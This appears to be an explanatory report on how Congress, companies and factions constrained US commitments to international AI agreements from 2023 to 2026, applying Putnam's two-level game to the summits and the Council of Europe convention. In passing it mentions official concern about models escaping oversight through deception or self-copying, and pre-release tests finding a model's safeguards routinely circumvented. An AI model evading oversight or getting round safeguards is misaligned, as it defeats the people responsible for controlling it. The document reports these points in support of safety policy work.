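# American domestic politics and United States commitments to international AI agreements, 2023 to 2026

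## How domestic approval limits what the United States can agree to on AI

International agreements on artificial intelligence are recent, and most of them create no legal duties. In November 2023 Britain held the first summit of governments on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and the United States under President Joe Biden signed its declaration. Biden's administration signed another in Seoul in May 2024. President Donald Trump's administration refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, signed the one in New Delhi a year later, and opened a formal dialogue on AI with China in September 2026. Trump was president during both the Paris and New Delhi summits, so a change of president cannot explain the shift between them, though it might explain the break between Seoul and Paris.

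What the United States can agree to on AI depends partly on people who do not take part in the negotiations, including senators, technology companies, state governments and campaigners. Whether a president needs their consent to an agreement depends on its legal form and on what it requires, and of whom.

### Bargaining at two tables

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) describes international negotiation as a "two-level game", in which a national leader bargains with foreign leaders at Level I and with legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own advisers at Level II. A deal reached at Level I needs "ratification" at Level II, by which Putnam means any domestic decision, formal or informal, that the deal requires to take effect. A Senate vote is one example. Ratification can also fail if trade unions in a debtor country refuse to cooperate with an austerity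 plan that their government has negotiated with the International Monetary Fund.

The "win-set" is the set of all possible international agreements that would gain the necessary majority at home "when simply voted up or down". The vote is up or down because both countries must approve the same text, so a legislature that amends it has in effect rejected it, unless the other side accepts the change. The people voting therefore compare the text with no agreement, rather than with a better one that nobody has negotiated.

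A government's win-set is the range of agreements it could get approved at home. Two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap, so large win-sets make agreement more likely. But a small win-set can strengthen a negotiator's position, because someone who can truthfully say "I could never get it accepted at home" is hard to pressure into concessions. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that the treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Talks deadlock, however, if one side's win-set becomes too small to overlap with the other's.

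Small win-sets also create a risk of what Putnam called "involuntary defection", in which a government makes a promise in good faith and then cannot keep it. In his American example, negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s agreed to abolish a customs rule known as the American Selling Price, but Congress would not go along. Foreign governments remember such failures, and they may discount an American promise even when they believe the person making it.

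Putnam traced the size of a win-set to domestic preferences and coalitions, to institutions, and to the negotiator's strategy.

Preferences affect the win-set mainly through how much people would lose if the talks failed. Putnam thought self-sufficient countries such as the United States were awkward partners because most of their citizens would lose little, and so could be choosy about terms. The win-set also depends on who takes part. When the burdens of an agreement fall on a few firms or groups, they will have special influence over its fate. Public controversy often draws in people who do not much mind failure, which also shrinks the win-set.

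Division at home can sometimes give a negotiator more room, as a voting example from Putnam shows. Suppose 45 percent of constituents like agreement A and would rather have nothing than agreement B. Another 45 percent like B and would rather have nothing than A. The remaining 10 percent prefer B but would take either over nothing. A and B would each win 55 percent against no agreement, so the negotiator can bring home either. Now suppose that 90 percent like A and would rather have nothing than B, while the same 10 percent would still take either. Only A can pass, so the negotiator for the more united country has less room. Washington's factions on AI disagree in something like the first way, and a deal's chances depend on whether a middle group exists that would take an imperfect deal over none.

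Domestic institutions affect the size of the win-set. A two-thirds voting requirement makes it smaller than a simple majority would, while party discipline makes it larger, because a leader who can rely on the governing party's votes can agree to more. Congress has sometimes enlarged the American win-set deliberately. After the American Selling Price affair, it passed a trade law in 1974 that guaranteed negotiators a yes-or-no vote on the finished deal, without amendments.

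Negotiators can also try to expand their own win-sets. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects in return for their votes on the Panama Canal treaty. Foreign pressure can also expand a win-set if someone at home already wants what the foreigners are asking for. At the 1978 Bonn summit, Carter promised to free domestic oil prices, which Congress had blocked and his closest political aides opposed. Some of his economic officials favoured the step, and American negotiators had occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press harder for it. Putnam concluded that the foreign pressure was necessary but would have failed without the domestic faction. He also warned that pressure is more likely to backfire when the public sees its source as an adversary, a warning relevant to any talks with China.

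This is a framework for asking questions, and Putnam granted that "metaphors are not theories". He accused rival scholars who explained foreign policy by the "strength" of a state of coming close to tautology, and the win-set is open to the same charge. Saying that the United States signed a text because the text lay inside its win-set explains nothing if the signature is the only evidence of where the win-set ended. Analysts need independent evidence of the boundary, such as a vote count, a clause that negotiators dropped under pressure, or a bill that failed.

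Putnam also simplified by treating each country as having one chief negotiator, with everyone else as constituents. The political scientist Helen Milner revised this in her 1997 book *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (reviewed in Drezner 1998). In her model, at least two actors, such as an executive and a legislature, share the power to decide. Interest groups also influence the outcome, partly by telling legislators what a proposed agreement would do. Whether a country can cooperate depends on what these actors want, what powers the institutions give them, and how much each knows. Milner also argued that this internal contest shapes cooperation more than the fear that other countries will cheat or gain more from the deal. That claim is hard to test on AI because the fear that China will gain more is itself a position that American politicians hold and campaign on.

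### Five ways to make a commitment, and who can stop each

The Constitution describes only one way to make an international agreement, the treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Presidents mostly use executive agreements, which don't go to the Senate for that vote. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, cites estimates that executive agreements have made up more than 90 percent of US international agreements.

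A **non-binding declaration** is the easiest route and the one the AI summits have used. An official signs a political statement that creates no legal duty and needs no vote, so nobody outside the executive branch can formally block it. The declaration can still carry what Mulligan calls "significant moral and political incentives for compliance", but it gives the president no new power over companies, and a later president can ignore it.

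An executive agreement binds the United States under international law. The president needs legal authority to make one, which can come from an earlier treaty, an act of Congress, or the president's own constitutional powers. The 1973 accord that ended American participation in the Vietnam War rested on the president's own powers. If the Constitution gives the president exclusive authority over the subject, as with recognising a foreign government, such an agreement may stand even if Congress objects. But when the president's authority is unclear and Congress objects, Mulligan finds it uncertain whether courts would give the agreement effect. An AI agreement that the president made alone and that put duties on private developers would probably face the same uncertainty, since the power to regulate commerce belongs to Congress.

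Congress can authorise an executive agreement by passing an ordinary law, before or after the negotiation. The CLOUD Act of 2018 authorised data-sharing agreements with certain foreign governments in advance. Congress approved the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada in 2020, after negotiations had finished. Both chambers must pass the same bill, so either can stop it. The president must then sign the bill, or two-thirds of each chamber must override a veto. A minority in the Senate can often block a bill too, because ending debate there has traditionally required 60 votes.

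Two-thirds of the senators voting must consent to a treaty, so if all 100 vote, 67 must agree and 34 can block it. No party holds 67 seats, before or after the 2026 midterm elections, so a treaty needs support from both. Senators can also attach conditions to their consent, and the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them. International lawyers use the word "treaty" more broadly, for any binding agreement, so they count the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention as a treaty regardless of which domestic procedure a president might use to join it.

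According to Mulligan, no court has held that executive agreements can always replace treaties, or said which subjects must go to the Senate as treaties. The United States joined the World Trade Organization with the approval of ordinary majorities in Congress, and the Obama administration joined the Paris climate agreement as an executive agreement. A president who wants a deal can therefore look for the route that requires the fewest people's approval.

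Many agreements have provisions that courts cannot enforce until Congress passes a law to carry them out, so the House of Representatives can have a say even over a treaty. This is a serious constraint on AI agreements. Pouget and O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Reconciling the U.S. Approach to AI*, surveyed federal policy in the spring before the Bletchley summit and found that Congress had funded AI research and the government's own use of AI but had avoided new rules for private companies. Without new laws, federal agencies could only reinterpret the powers they already had. White House guidance filled some of the gap, but it could change with each administration. A president in that position can promise foreign governments that American companies will test their models, but may have no legal means of making them do it.

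The last arrangement is a **review law**, which lets a president conclude a deal but gives Congress a chance to object. The model is the Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Congress passed in 2015 so that it could review Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026), the president must send Congress any agreement related to Iran's nuclear programme within five days, together with side documents, an assessment of whether the United States can verify compliance, and a certification that the terms serve American goals. During the 30-day review that follows, the president may not relax sanctions that Congress has written into law. Unusually, the act covers political commitments as well as binding ones, so a similar law for AI could cover summit declarations, which otherwise do not go to Congress at all.

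The act constrains the president less than it appears to. If Congress does nothing, the president may go ahead after 30 days. If Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, the president can veto it. Even if Congress overrides the veto, the resolution blocks only the sanctions relief and leaves the agreement in place. A treaty needs the support of 67 senators, but under the review act 34 senators are enough to save the deal because they can prevent Congress from overriding the veto.

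On June 18, 2026, the Trump administration sent Congress a memorandum of understanding with Iran. On June 22, well within the act's 30-day review period, the Treasury paused sanctions on Iranian oil. Duncan Hollis and Orde Kittrie, law professors and former State Department lawyers, argued in Small Wars Journal's *Why Hasn’t the Trump Administration Complied with the Law* (2026) that this looked inconsistent with the act, and that the administration had also failed to supply the required assessment and certification. Responsible Statecraft quoted Vice President JD Vance as "quite confident" that the administration could lift the sanctions temporarily without going to Congress. The law is not entirely clear, since the Congressional Research Service had noted that a bare promise to negotiate later might fall outside the act. Still, the episode suggests that a review law constrains a president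 only to the extent that the president accepts that it applies or Congress is willing to fight over it.

Semafor reported a rare consensus among legislators of both parties that any final nuclear deal with Iran must get a vote in Congress. An article in Just Security argued instead that the act complicates every negotiation with Iran and that Congress should repeal it, or at least allow sanctions relief during the review. Agreements with other countries continued to go to Congress with less controversy. In August 2026, the administration submitted a 30-year nuclear cooperation agreement that could let Saudi Arabia enrich its own reactor fuel, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress for review* (2026).

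### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how preferences and voting rules combine. It rates the strictness of an AI agreement from 0 (no agreement) to 100 (the tightest limits anyone proposes). Each politician has an ideal strictness, p, and likes a text less the further it is from p. No agreement and a text at 2p are equally far from p, so the politician prefers any text between 0 and 2p to no agreement.

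In a hypothetical Senate of five, the senators' ideal levels of strictness are 5, 15, 30, 45 and 60. Each accepts a text up to twice as strict as their ideal, so their limits are 10, 30, 60, 90 and 100, with the last capped at the top of the scale. The president's ideal is 20, so the president's limit is 40. A majority of three will accept a text as strict as 60. A treaty needs two-thirds, which here means four votes, so it can be no stricter than 30, the limit of the senator who must cast the fourth vote.

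Suppose a foreign partner now insists on 35. The president would rather have 20 but prefers 35 to no agreement, and could conclude it as an executive agreement if the legal authority exists. A majority of the Senate would also support it, but as a treaty the same text would fail by one vote.

If the partner would in fact settle for 25, the treaty rule becomes an advantage. As in the Panama tactic, the president can truthfully say that nothing above 30 will pass, and so get a text closer to 20 than the partner wanted.

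If events or lobbying persuade the senator at 15 to move to 40, four senators will accept anything up to 60, and the treaty passes at 35. The tightest limit on any deal is then the president's own, at 40. The treaty can also pass without a change in the senator's ideal, which is Putnam's point about the cost of failure. If a serious accident makes everyone see the absence of an agreement as ten points worse, each limit rises by ten. The senator still at 15 will then accept up to 40, so the treaty passes.

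In the final case, the persuaded senator stays at 40 and the president's ideal moves from 20 to 5. The president now accepts nothing above 10. Four of the five senators would vote for a text at 60, but senators cannot negotiate or sign one, so no route can produce an agreement at 35.

The strictest agreement that each route can carry, counting the president's consent as well as the senators', is as follows.

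| Situation | Executive agreement, president alone | Agreement with a Senate majority | Treaty, four of five senators |
|---|---|---|---|
| President at 20, senators at 5, 15, 30, 45, 60 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Senator at 15 moves to 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| President then moves to 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A review law would change little here. Overriding a veto takes four of the five senators, and in the starting position two of them accept anything up to 90. The Senate could therefore block only agreements above 90, and the president already rejects anything above 40. The example leaves out the House. It also puts every disagreement on a single scale, although politicians can want strict limits for China and loose ones for American firms.

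### When the president is the veto

The bottom row of the table matters most for understanding the American record. When the United States refuses an agreement, it is not always because Congress or the companies would have blocked it. Putnam pointed out that the chief negotiator also holds a veto, and can refuse a deal that would have passed at home. His example is the Treaty of Versailles. On the best evidence available to him, perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate in 1919 favoured the treaty with certain reservations, which Britain and France could have accepted. President Woodrow Wilson would not accept them, and told the French ambassador, "I shall consent to nothing."

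American law also makes it easier for a president to refuse an agreement than to make one. In a debate on June 16, 2026, Tim Kaine, the Democratic senator who takes credit for the Iran review act, said the president has to submit a deal to Congress but does not have to submit a refusal to make one (Congressional Record, 2026). Kaine was arguing for a vote to restrain the war with Iran, but his point applies to any subject on which Congress might want an agreement more than the president does. The Supreme Court treats the power to negotiate treaties as the president's alone, so Congress cannot make the agreement itself. It can urge the president to negotiate, and it can pass a domestic law with the same content, over a veto if it has the votes.

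A refusal to sign a non-binding declaration, which needs nobody's vote, is weak evidence of a domestic veto and better evidence of what the president wanted. But presidents depend on particular supporters, and Putnam expected them to avoid deals that would force them to build a new coalition, even if those deals could win approval. A president may reject a text out of conviction or to avoid angering donors and allies, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which. It helps to know whether the president held the same view before the lobbying began, and whether the United States signed later texts that left out the objectionable parts.

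### Who wants what

Several loose coalitions press on the president and Congress over AI.

The light-regulation camp consists of companies, investors and officials who want few AI rules, and one national standard instead of differing state laws. They mostly want an international agreement to secure open markets and compatible technical standards, with no new duties for American developers.

Security hawks in both parties treat AI mainly as a contest with China and want tight controls on technology. They can support an agreement that brings allies into those controls, but they distrust one under which the United States would hold back based on a Chinese promise. Distrust of China is easy to find in the Senate. On the day of Kaine's speech, the Senate adopted, without objection, a resolution by the Republican Rick Scott condemning the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, who Scott said was "not a partner."

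Safety advocates are the researchers, campaigners and legislators who fear severe harm from advanced AI and want binding limits or tests. They generally want China to be part of an agreement, because limits that bind only one of the two leading countries would leave much of the danger in place.

Republicans and conservative activists on the populist right, who distrust large technology companies, often oppose letting federal law override state law (preemption). They may like strict rules for Silicon Valley but still dislike an international body that proposes them.

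State governments also have a stake, since many have passed or considered AI laws. A treaty that takes effect without further legislation outranks state law, so a strong international agreement could remove rules that a state wanted to keep, or set a national minimum that its legislators had failed to get.

The parties do not line up neatly with any of these groups. Pouget and O'Shaughnessy noted that congressional Republicans rebuked Biden's main statement of AI principles in 2022, a voluntary document that strongly emphasized civil rights. They also found that the AI guidance of Biden and of Trump's first term overlapped considerably in substance, though the rhetoric differed greatly. People also move between the coalitions or belong to more than one. A senator can vote with the hawks on chip exports, with the populist right on state laws, and with the safety advocates on a testing bill.

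## Signing at Bletchley and Seoul under Biden, 2023 and 2024

Between November 2023 and November 2024 the Biden administration joined international statements on AI at Bletchley, Seoul and San Francisco. All were non-binding, so none needed a vote in Congress. Republicans controlled the House of Representatives throughout the period, and Democrats and their allies held only 51 of the 100 Senate seats. A commitment that depended on a new law would have needed Republican votes in both chambers. Biden's officials instead made promises they could start to keep with the president's existing powers and the cooperation of a few companies.

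### What the United States accepted

Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the European Union joined *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to them, and support an international network of safety research.

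The wording left each government free to decide what to do. The signatories "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities, but did not commit to requiring it. The text twice allows approaches to vary with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". That phrase allowed the United States, which had no general AI law, to sign alongside the European Union, which was then finishing a detailed one.

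On the summit's second day a smaller group discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement, lists ten countries, the European Union and a group of developers that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They recognised the importance of bringing together governments and the companies building AI in their countries. China took part in agreeing the general principles but was not on this list, so the United States discussed testing actual models with its allies and partners.

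The leaders of the same ten countries and the European Union adopted the Seoul Declaration, which has an annexed statement of intent on safety science, on May 21, 2024. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a longer statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three documents. China signed none of them.

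The leaders backed the creation of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and develop testing methods, and stated a "shared ambition" to connect the institutes in a network. Their ministers were more specific about the dangers, naming models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons and models that could escape human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

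In their statement, the ministers recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own jurisdictions. This came closer to a promise about domestic regulation than anything at Bletchley. They also spoke of an increasing role in promoting outside evaluations of models that could pose severe risks. The administration could promote such evaluations but could not require them of every developer.

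The United States also accepted social and environmental aims at Seoul. The leaders called for policies that promote "socio-cultural, linguistic, and gender diversity" and for environmentally sustainable AI, and the ministers encouraged developers to consider their energy use. These aims caused Biden no political trouble at home, since his administration was already pursuing similar ones in its domestic AI policy, but they were much less likely to suit a Republican successor.

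Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. According to the UK government, the companies came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, and agreed to take advice from governments and safety institutes when setting the thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk unmanageable.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from nine countries and the European Commission. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recounts that Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement of intent but were not in the launch group, while Kenya was in the group but had not signed. The network's mission statement (2024) described the members as technical organisations, and nothing in their plans gave the network power over a company or a government.

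The American institute chaired the network, whose members chose three priorities: the risks of AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses), and risk assessment for advanced systems. Governments and charities put up $11 million for research on the first. TIME reported that the American and British institutes had just shared preliminary results from testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and that both found its safeguards could be "routinely circumvented".

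### How approval came together at home

The domestic groundwork for Bletchley began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined prominent researchers in signing a one-sentence statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. No government adopted the pause, but concern about losing control of advanced systems appeared in official texts on both sides of the Atlantic. Officials were also hearing this concern from the companies, so it is hard to tell how much influence the campaigners had.

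On July 21, 2023, Biden announced the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises. They agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numerical values a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model. The other five promises covered vulnerability reporting, ways to identify AI-made content, public reports on what each system can and cannot do, research on social harms, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The White House set no penalty for breaking these commitments.

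The administration had already consulted 20 foreign governments about the commitments, including Britain, Japan and India, and it presented the package as support for the coming British summit and for Japan's work on AI principles in the G7. In Putnam's terms, the White House was working at the domestic and international tables at once, though it got the companies' consent before taking roughly the same terms abroad.

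Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), made this a policy. It directed the secretary of state to encourage allies to support voluntary commitments "similar to those that United States companies have made". Two days later Vice President Kamala Harris and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, were in Britain for the summit.

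The order also made part of the July package mandatory. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require developers to report to the Commerce Department on their most powerful models. They had to describe their training plans, their measures against theft, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

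Until officials set a better definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters that could perform 10^20 operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would reach the 10^26 threshold in about twelve days. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about a fifth of that threshold, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. It required reports but no licence, and it gave the government no new power to stop a release.

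The order also offered something to security hawks, directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. For labour unions and civil rights groups, it included commitments on collective bargaining, discrimination and "equity". This breadth brought more of the Democratic coalition behind the order but also gave Republicans more to attack.

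In the same week, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute in a press release, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The department placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, and promised that it would work with Britain's new institute and others like it. In remarks that November, NIST (2023) described the American approach as combining "ambitious voluntary measures" with standards and evaluations.

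Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, ran nine private "AI Insight Forums" in the autumn of 2023 with one other Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners briefed senators. On the day of the executive order, The Washington Times (2023) reported Schumer's view that the Senate was months away from uniting around AI legislation. In May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, the four senators published a "roadmap" that called for spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and left the committees to write the rules. The forums produced no bill that governed developers, but Biden's diplomats could sign at Bletchley and Seoul without one.

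### Why large developers went along, and who objected

The companies gave up little. Seven adopted the July commitments at once, which suggests the commitments required few changes to what the companies were already doing or planning. Some were ready to accept more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing the most capable models. At the San Francisco meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported mandatory testing of advanced models but warned that governments would need to be careful about how they did it.

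Companies that sell AI worldwide also had an interest in who set the technical standards. In October 2024 the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), an advocacy group, led a letter asking Congress to give the safety institute a statutory basis before the end of the year. They wrote that failing to do so would "risk letting other countries write the rules". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's announcement, *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, more than 60 companies, non-profits and universities joined the effort. Technology firms and safety advocates could both support an institute that wrote test methods with industry's help and could not order anyone to use them.

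The institute depended on that support because it had no legal right to examine a model before release. It had to negotiate access, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to provide it. The companies could therefore withhold the domestic approval that Putnam calls ratification. If they had refused, the United States would have had little to contribute to the joint testing it had endorsed at Bletchley and Seoul.

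Opposition started as soon as Biden signed the order. NetChoice, an industry group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, warned that "red tape" could stall innovation and help China, according to The Washington Times. All three companies had signed the July commitments. They may have wanted credit for cooperating while NetChoice resisted legal requirements, or they may have disagreed with NetChoice. In any case, a company can willingly make a promise and still object when the government turns part of it into a legal duty.

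Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that voluntary guidelines would grow into a "back-door regulatory regime". The libertarian Cato Institute objected to the order's scale and its use of the Defense Production Act, and contrasted the order with Trump's first-term orders, which had aimed to remove barriers to AI. TIME reported that the technology association TechNet also opposed it. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, criticised attempts to regulate "math, FLOPs and R&D" (FLOPs are the arithmetic operations that the order counted). He said the firm would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. Venture capitalists who invest in AI also fought SB 1047, California's 2024 bill on frontier AI safety.

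NetChoice's vice president, Carl Szabo, told TIME that the order burdened small businesses trying to enter the market. His criticism fits the reporting duty poorly, since that duty applied only to training runs that few companies in the world could afford. It fits the rest of the order better. The order directed dozens of agencies to write guidance, and a small company could not know which parts would later become binding.

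The critics had no vote on the summit texts, but they could campaign against the president whose administration had signed them.

### How much Republicans agreed to

Thierer later described Biden's executive order as the turning point of this period. In the R Street Institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI executive order*, he said that it "derailed the bipartisan momentum for legislative action" and that the White House should have worked with Congress first. If he is right, there was a bipartisan consensus in 2023 before the order disrupted it.

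Some Republicans were willing to legislate, including Young, Rounds and Josh Hawley, a populist Missouri senator. In September 2023, Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal published a framework that proposed an independent body to license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. This was much stricter than anything in Biden's order or the Bletchley text.

But Ted Cruz, the most important Republican on AI regulation, had doubts well before October. He was the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees NIST. In June 2023 he said, "Congress doesn't know what the hell it's doing in this area" (Nextgov/FCW, *Congress 'doesn't know what the hell it's doing' in AI regulation*, 2023). In a release the committee posted on September 12, seven weeks before the order, he demanded answers about the Federal Trade Commission's "lawless attempt at regulating AI". That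 autumn he also warned against "heavy-handed" rules and any requirement for prior approval (Akin, *Sen. Ted Cruz (R-TX) Calls for US Leadership on AI*, 2023). A licensing bill like Hawley's would have had to overcome this resistance whatever Biden did.

Cooperation on smaller measures continued after the order, which doesn't fit Thierer's account well. In January 2024, according to Akin's *"Group of Four" Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024), the Republicans Rounds and Young joined Schumer and Heinrich in asking for $10 million to set up the safety institute, and Congress provided it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, both Republicans praised the funding alongside Heinrich and the committee's Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell. The funding was the closest Congress came to approving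 what Biden's officials had started at Bletchley.

In one session in the summer of 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a batch of bipartisan AI bills, one of which would have written the safety institute into law, while Cruz proposed rescinding Biden's order, according to FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI*. In an opening statement, which the committee released as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz accused large technology companies and the "Radical Left" of working together to regulate AI at the expense of entrepreneurs. He was now using the companies' support, which had helped Biden in 2023, as an argument against the policy.

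Polls suggested that Republican voters were more cautious than Cruz. In a survey by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, 75 percent of Republicans and 75 percent of Democrats preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be first. The wording favoured that answer, because few people will choose haste over care. AI was also not yet a top concern for voters (Fortune 2024), so a candidate risked little by taking the less popular side.

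In 2023, Republicans and Democrats agreed on research, technical standards and a small testing body. They did not agree on duties for developers, and Republicans were already divided about those before Biden issued his order. The order probably deepened the division, since it tied the issue to a Democratic president a year before an election. The Bletchley and Seoul texts called for little beyond the research and testing that both parties would fund, which is one reason they caused little trouble in Congress.

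### Talking to China

China attended the Bletchley summit, but Biden's direct talks with Beijing were separate and covered much less. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks when they met in California in November 2023, two weeks after the summit. Officials from the two countries met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement. They held no second round before Biden left office.

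The only specific result came in Lima on November 16, 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The understanding was spoken and included no way to check compliance. Each government recorded it in its own account of the meeting.

The Lima statement carried about as little political risk at home as a commitment to China could. The United States, Britain and France had already declared in 2022 that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so Biden gave up nothing. The idea also had some Republican support. In April 2023 Representative Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, had joined three Democrats in introducing a bill to stop autonomous systems from launching nuclear weapons. Hawks could welcome the statement because only China was being asked for something new. For the same reason, it is weak evidence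 of what Washington would have accepted where the United States had something to lose, such as limits on its own frontier models.

The political mood around the statement favored competition with China. Three days later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as capable as humans at every mental task. At the San Francisco meeting that week, Schumer supported the network of institutes partly to keep the Chinese Communist Party from writing "the rules of the road". Americans who wanted safety cooperation could win over hawks by presenting it as a way to compete with China, but that argument made it harder to include China later.

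### What a successor could undo

Several of Biden's allies saw early that the structure was fragile. On the day of the order, Cantwell (2023) said in *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI* that Congress must legislate "a permanent framework". Mark Warner, the Democratic chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, also called for more legislation. By July 2024 Congress had more than 80 AI bills before it. TIME thought it unlikely that any would soon become law, and none that imposed safety duties on frontier developers did.

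The safety institute shows how little Congress was ready to do. Britain had given the team that became its institute an initial £100 million, roughly twelve times the American sum. In April 2024 more than 80 organisations asked Congress to fund NIST's AI work in full, in a letter that the Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced with the Center for AI Safety and a software industry association. Amazon signed a further letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Information Technology Industry Council. The bill to give the institute a legal basis had sponsors from both parties and cleared committee, but it never reached a vote on the Senate floor. Bills often fail for lack of time, so this does not prove that a majority opposed it. But if so mild a measure could not pass with industry and safety advocates behind it, a treaty that imposed duties on developers had very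 poor prospects.

Executive action therefore let Biden sign quickly, but it also meant that the next president could reverse the policy. Trump began promising to cancel the order soon after Biden signed it. On July 8, 2024, the Republican Party (2024) put the promise in its platform, calling the order "dangerous" and saying that it "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI development. The party instead offered support for AI "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". The plank is two sentences long and does not mention the summits or the safety institute. The party was attacking domestic regulation and the order's language on equity, some of which closely resembled language in the Seoul texts.

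Trump cancelled the order with a signature on January 20, 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records, whereas repealing a law would have required both chambers of Congress. Dropping the summit declarations did not even require a signature. The institute was somewhat better protected because it had money from Congress and support from industry, but it too existed by decision of the executive branch, through the Commerce Department.

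TIME pointed out in 2024 that repeal might have little immediate effect on what officials knew, because most leading developers had agreed at Seoul to share safety-testing information with governments. Those promises did not depend on who was president, but the companies had made them to an administration that was asking for them, and they were free to reconsider once it left office.

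## The Council of Europe AI convention of 2024

On September 5, 2024, between the Seoul summit and the San Francisco meeting, the Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's convention on the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the only binding treaty on AI that the United States has signed. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the European Union. The United States is an observer there and has no vote.

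Signing the convention did not yet bind the United States. A signatory takes on the convention's duties only once it has ratified, by depositing a document that accepts them, and enough others have done the same. But because the duties would eventually be legally binding, American negotiators had to consider what their government could carry out domestically, and they got the wording changed accordingly.

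### What a party has to do

The convention applies existing human rights duties to AI and creates no new rights. Each party must have measures on transparency, accountability, privacy and equality (Council of Europe, 2024). People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and to learn enough to contest the system's decisions. Governments must assess risks, consider whether to ban particular uses, and set up independent oversight. They must also report on their progress within two years of joining. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* pointed out that the text sets no penalty for a government that fails to comply. A party can also leave on about three months' notice.

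Under Article 3, a party "shall apply this Convention" to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, the party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the convention's purpose. It must declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's principles and obligations to those actors or "by taking other appropriate measures".

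The whole convention applies when a welfare agency hires a contractor to screen benefit claims with AI. If a bank uses the same software to screen loan applications, the government has to address the risks but can choose its own "appropriate" measures. The text does not define "appropriate", so a government might argue that its existing consumer and anti-discrimination laws are enough. It can also amend the declaration that sets out its approach at any time.

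### How the clause on companies came about

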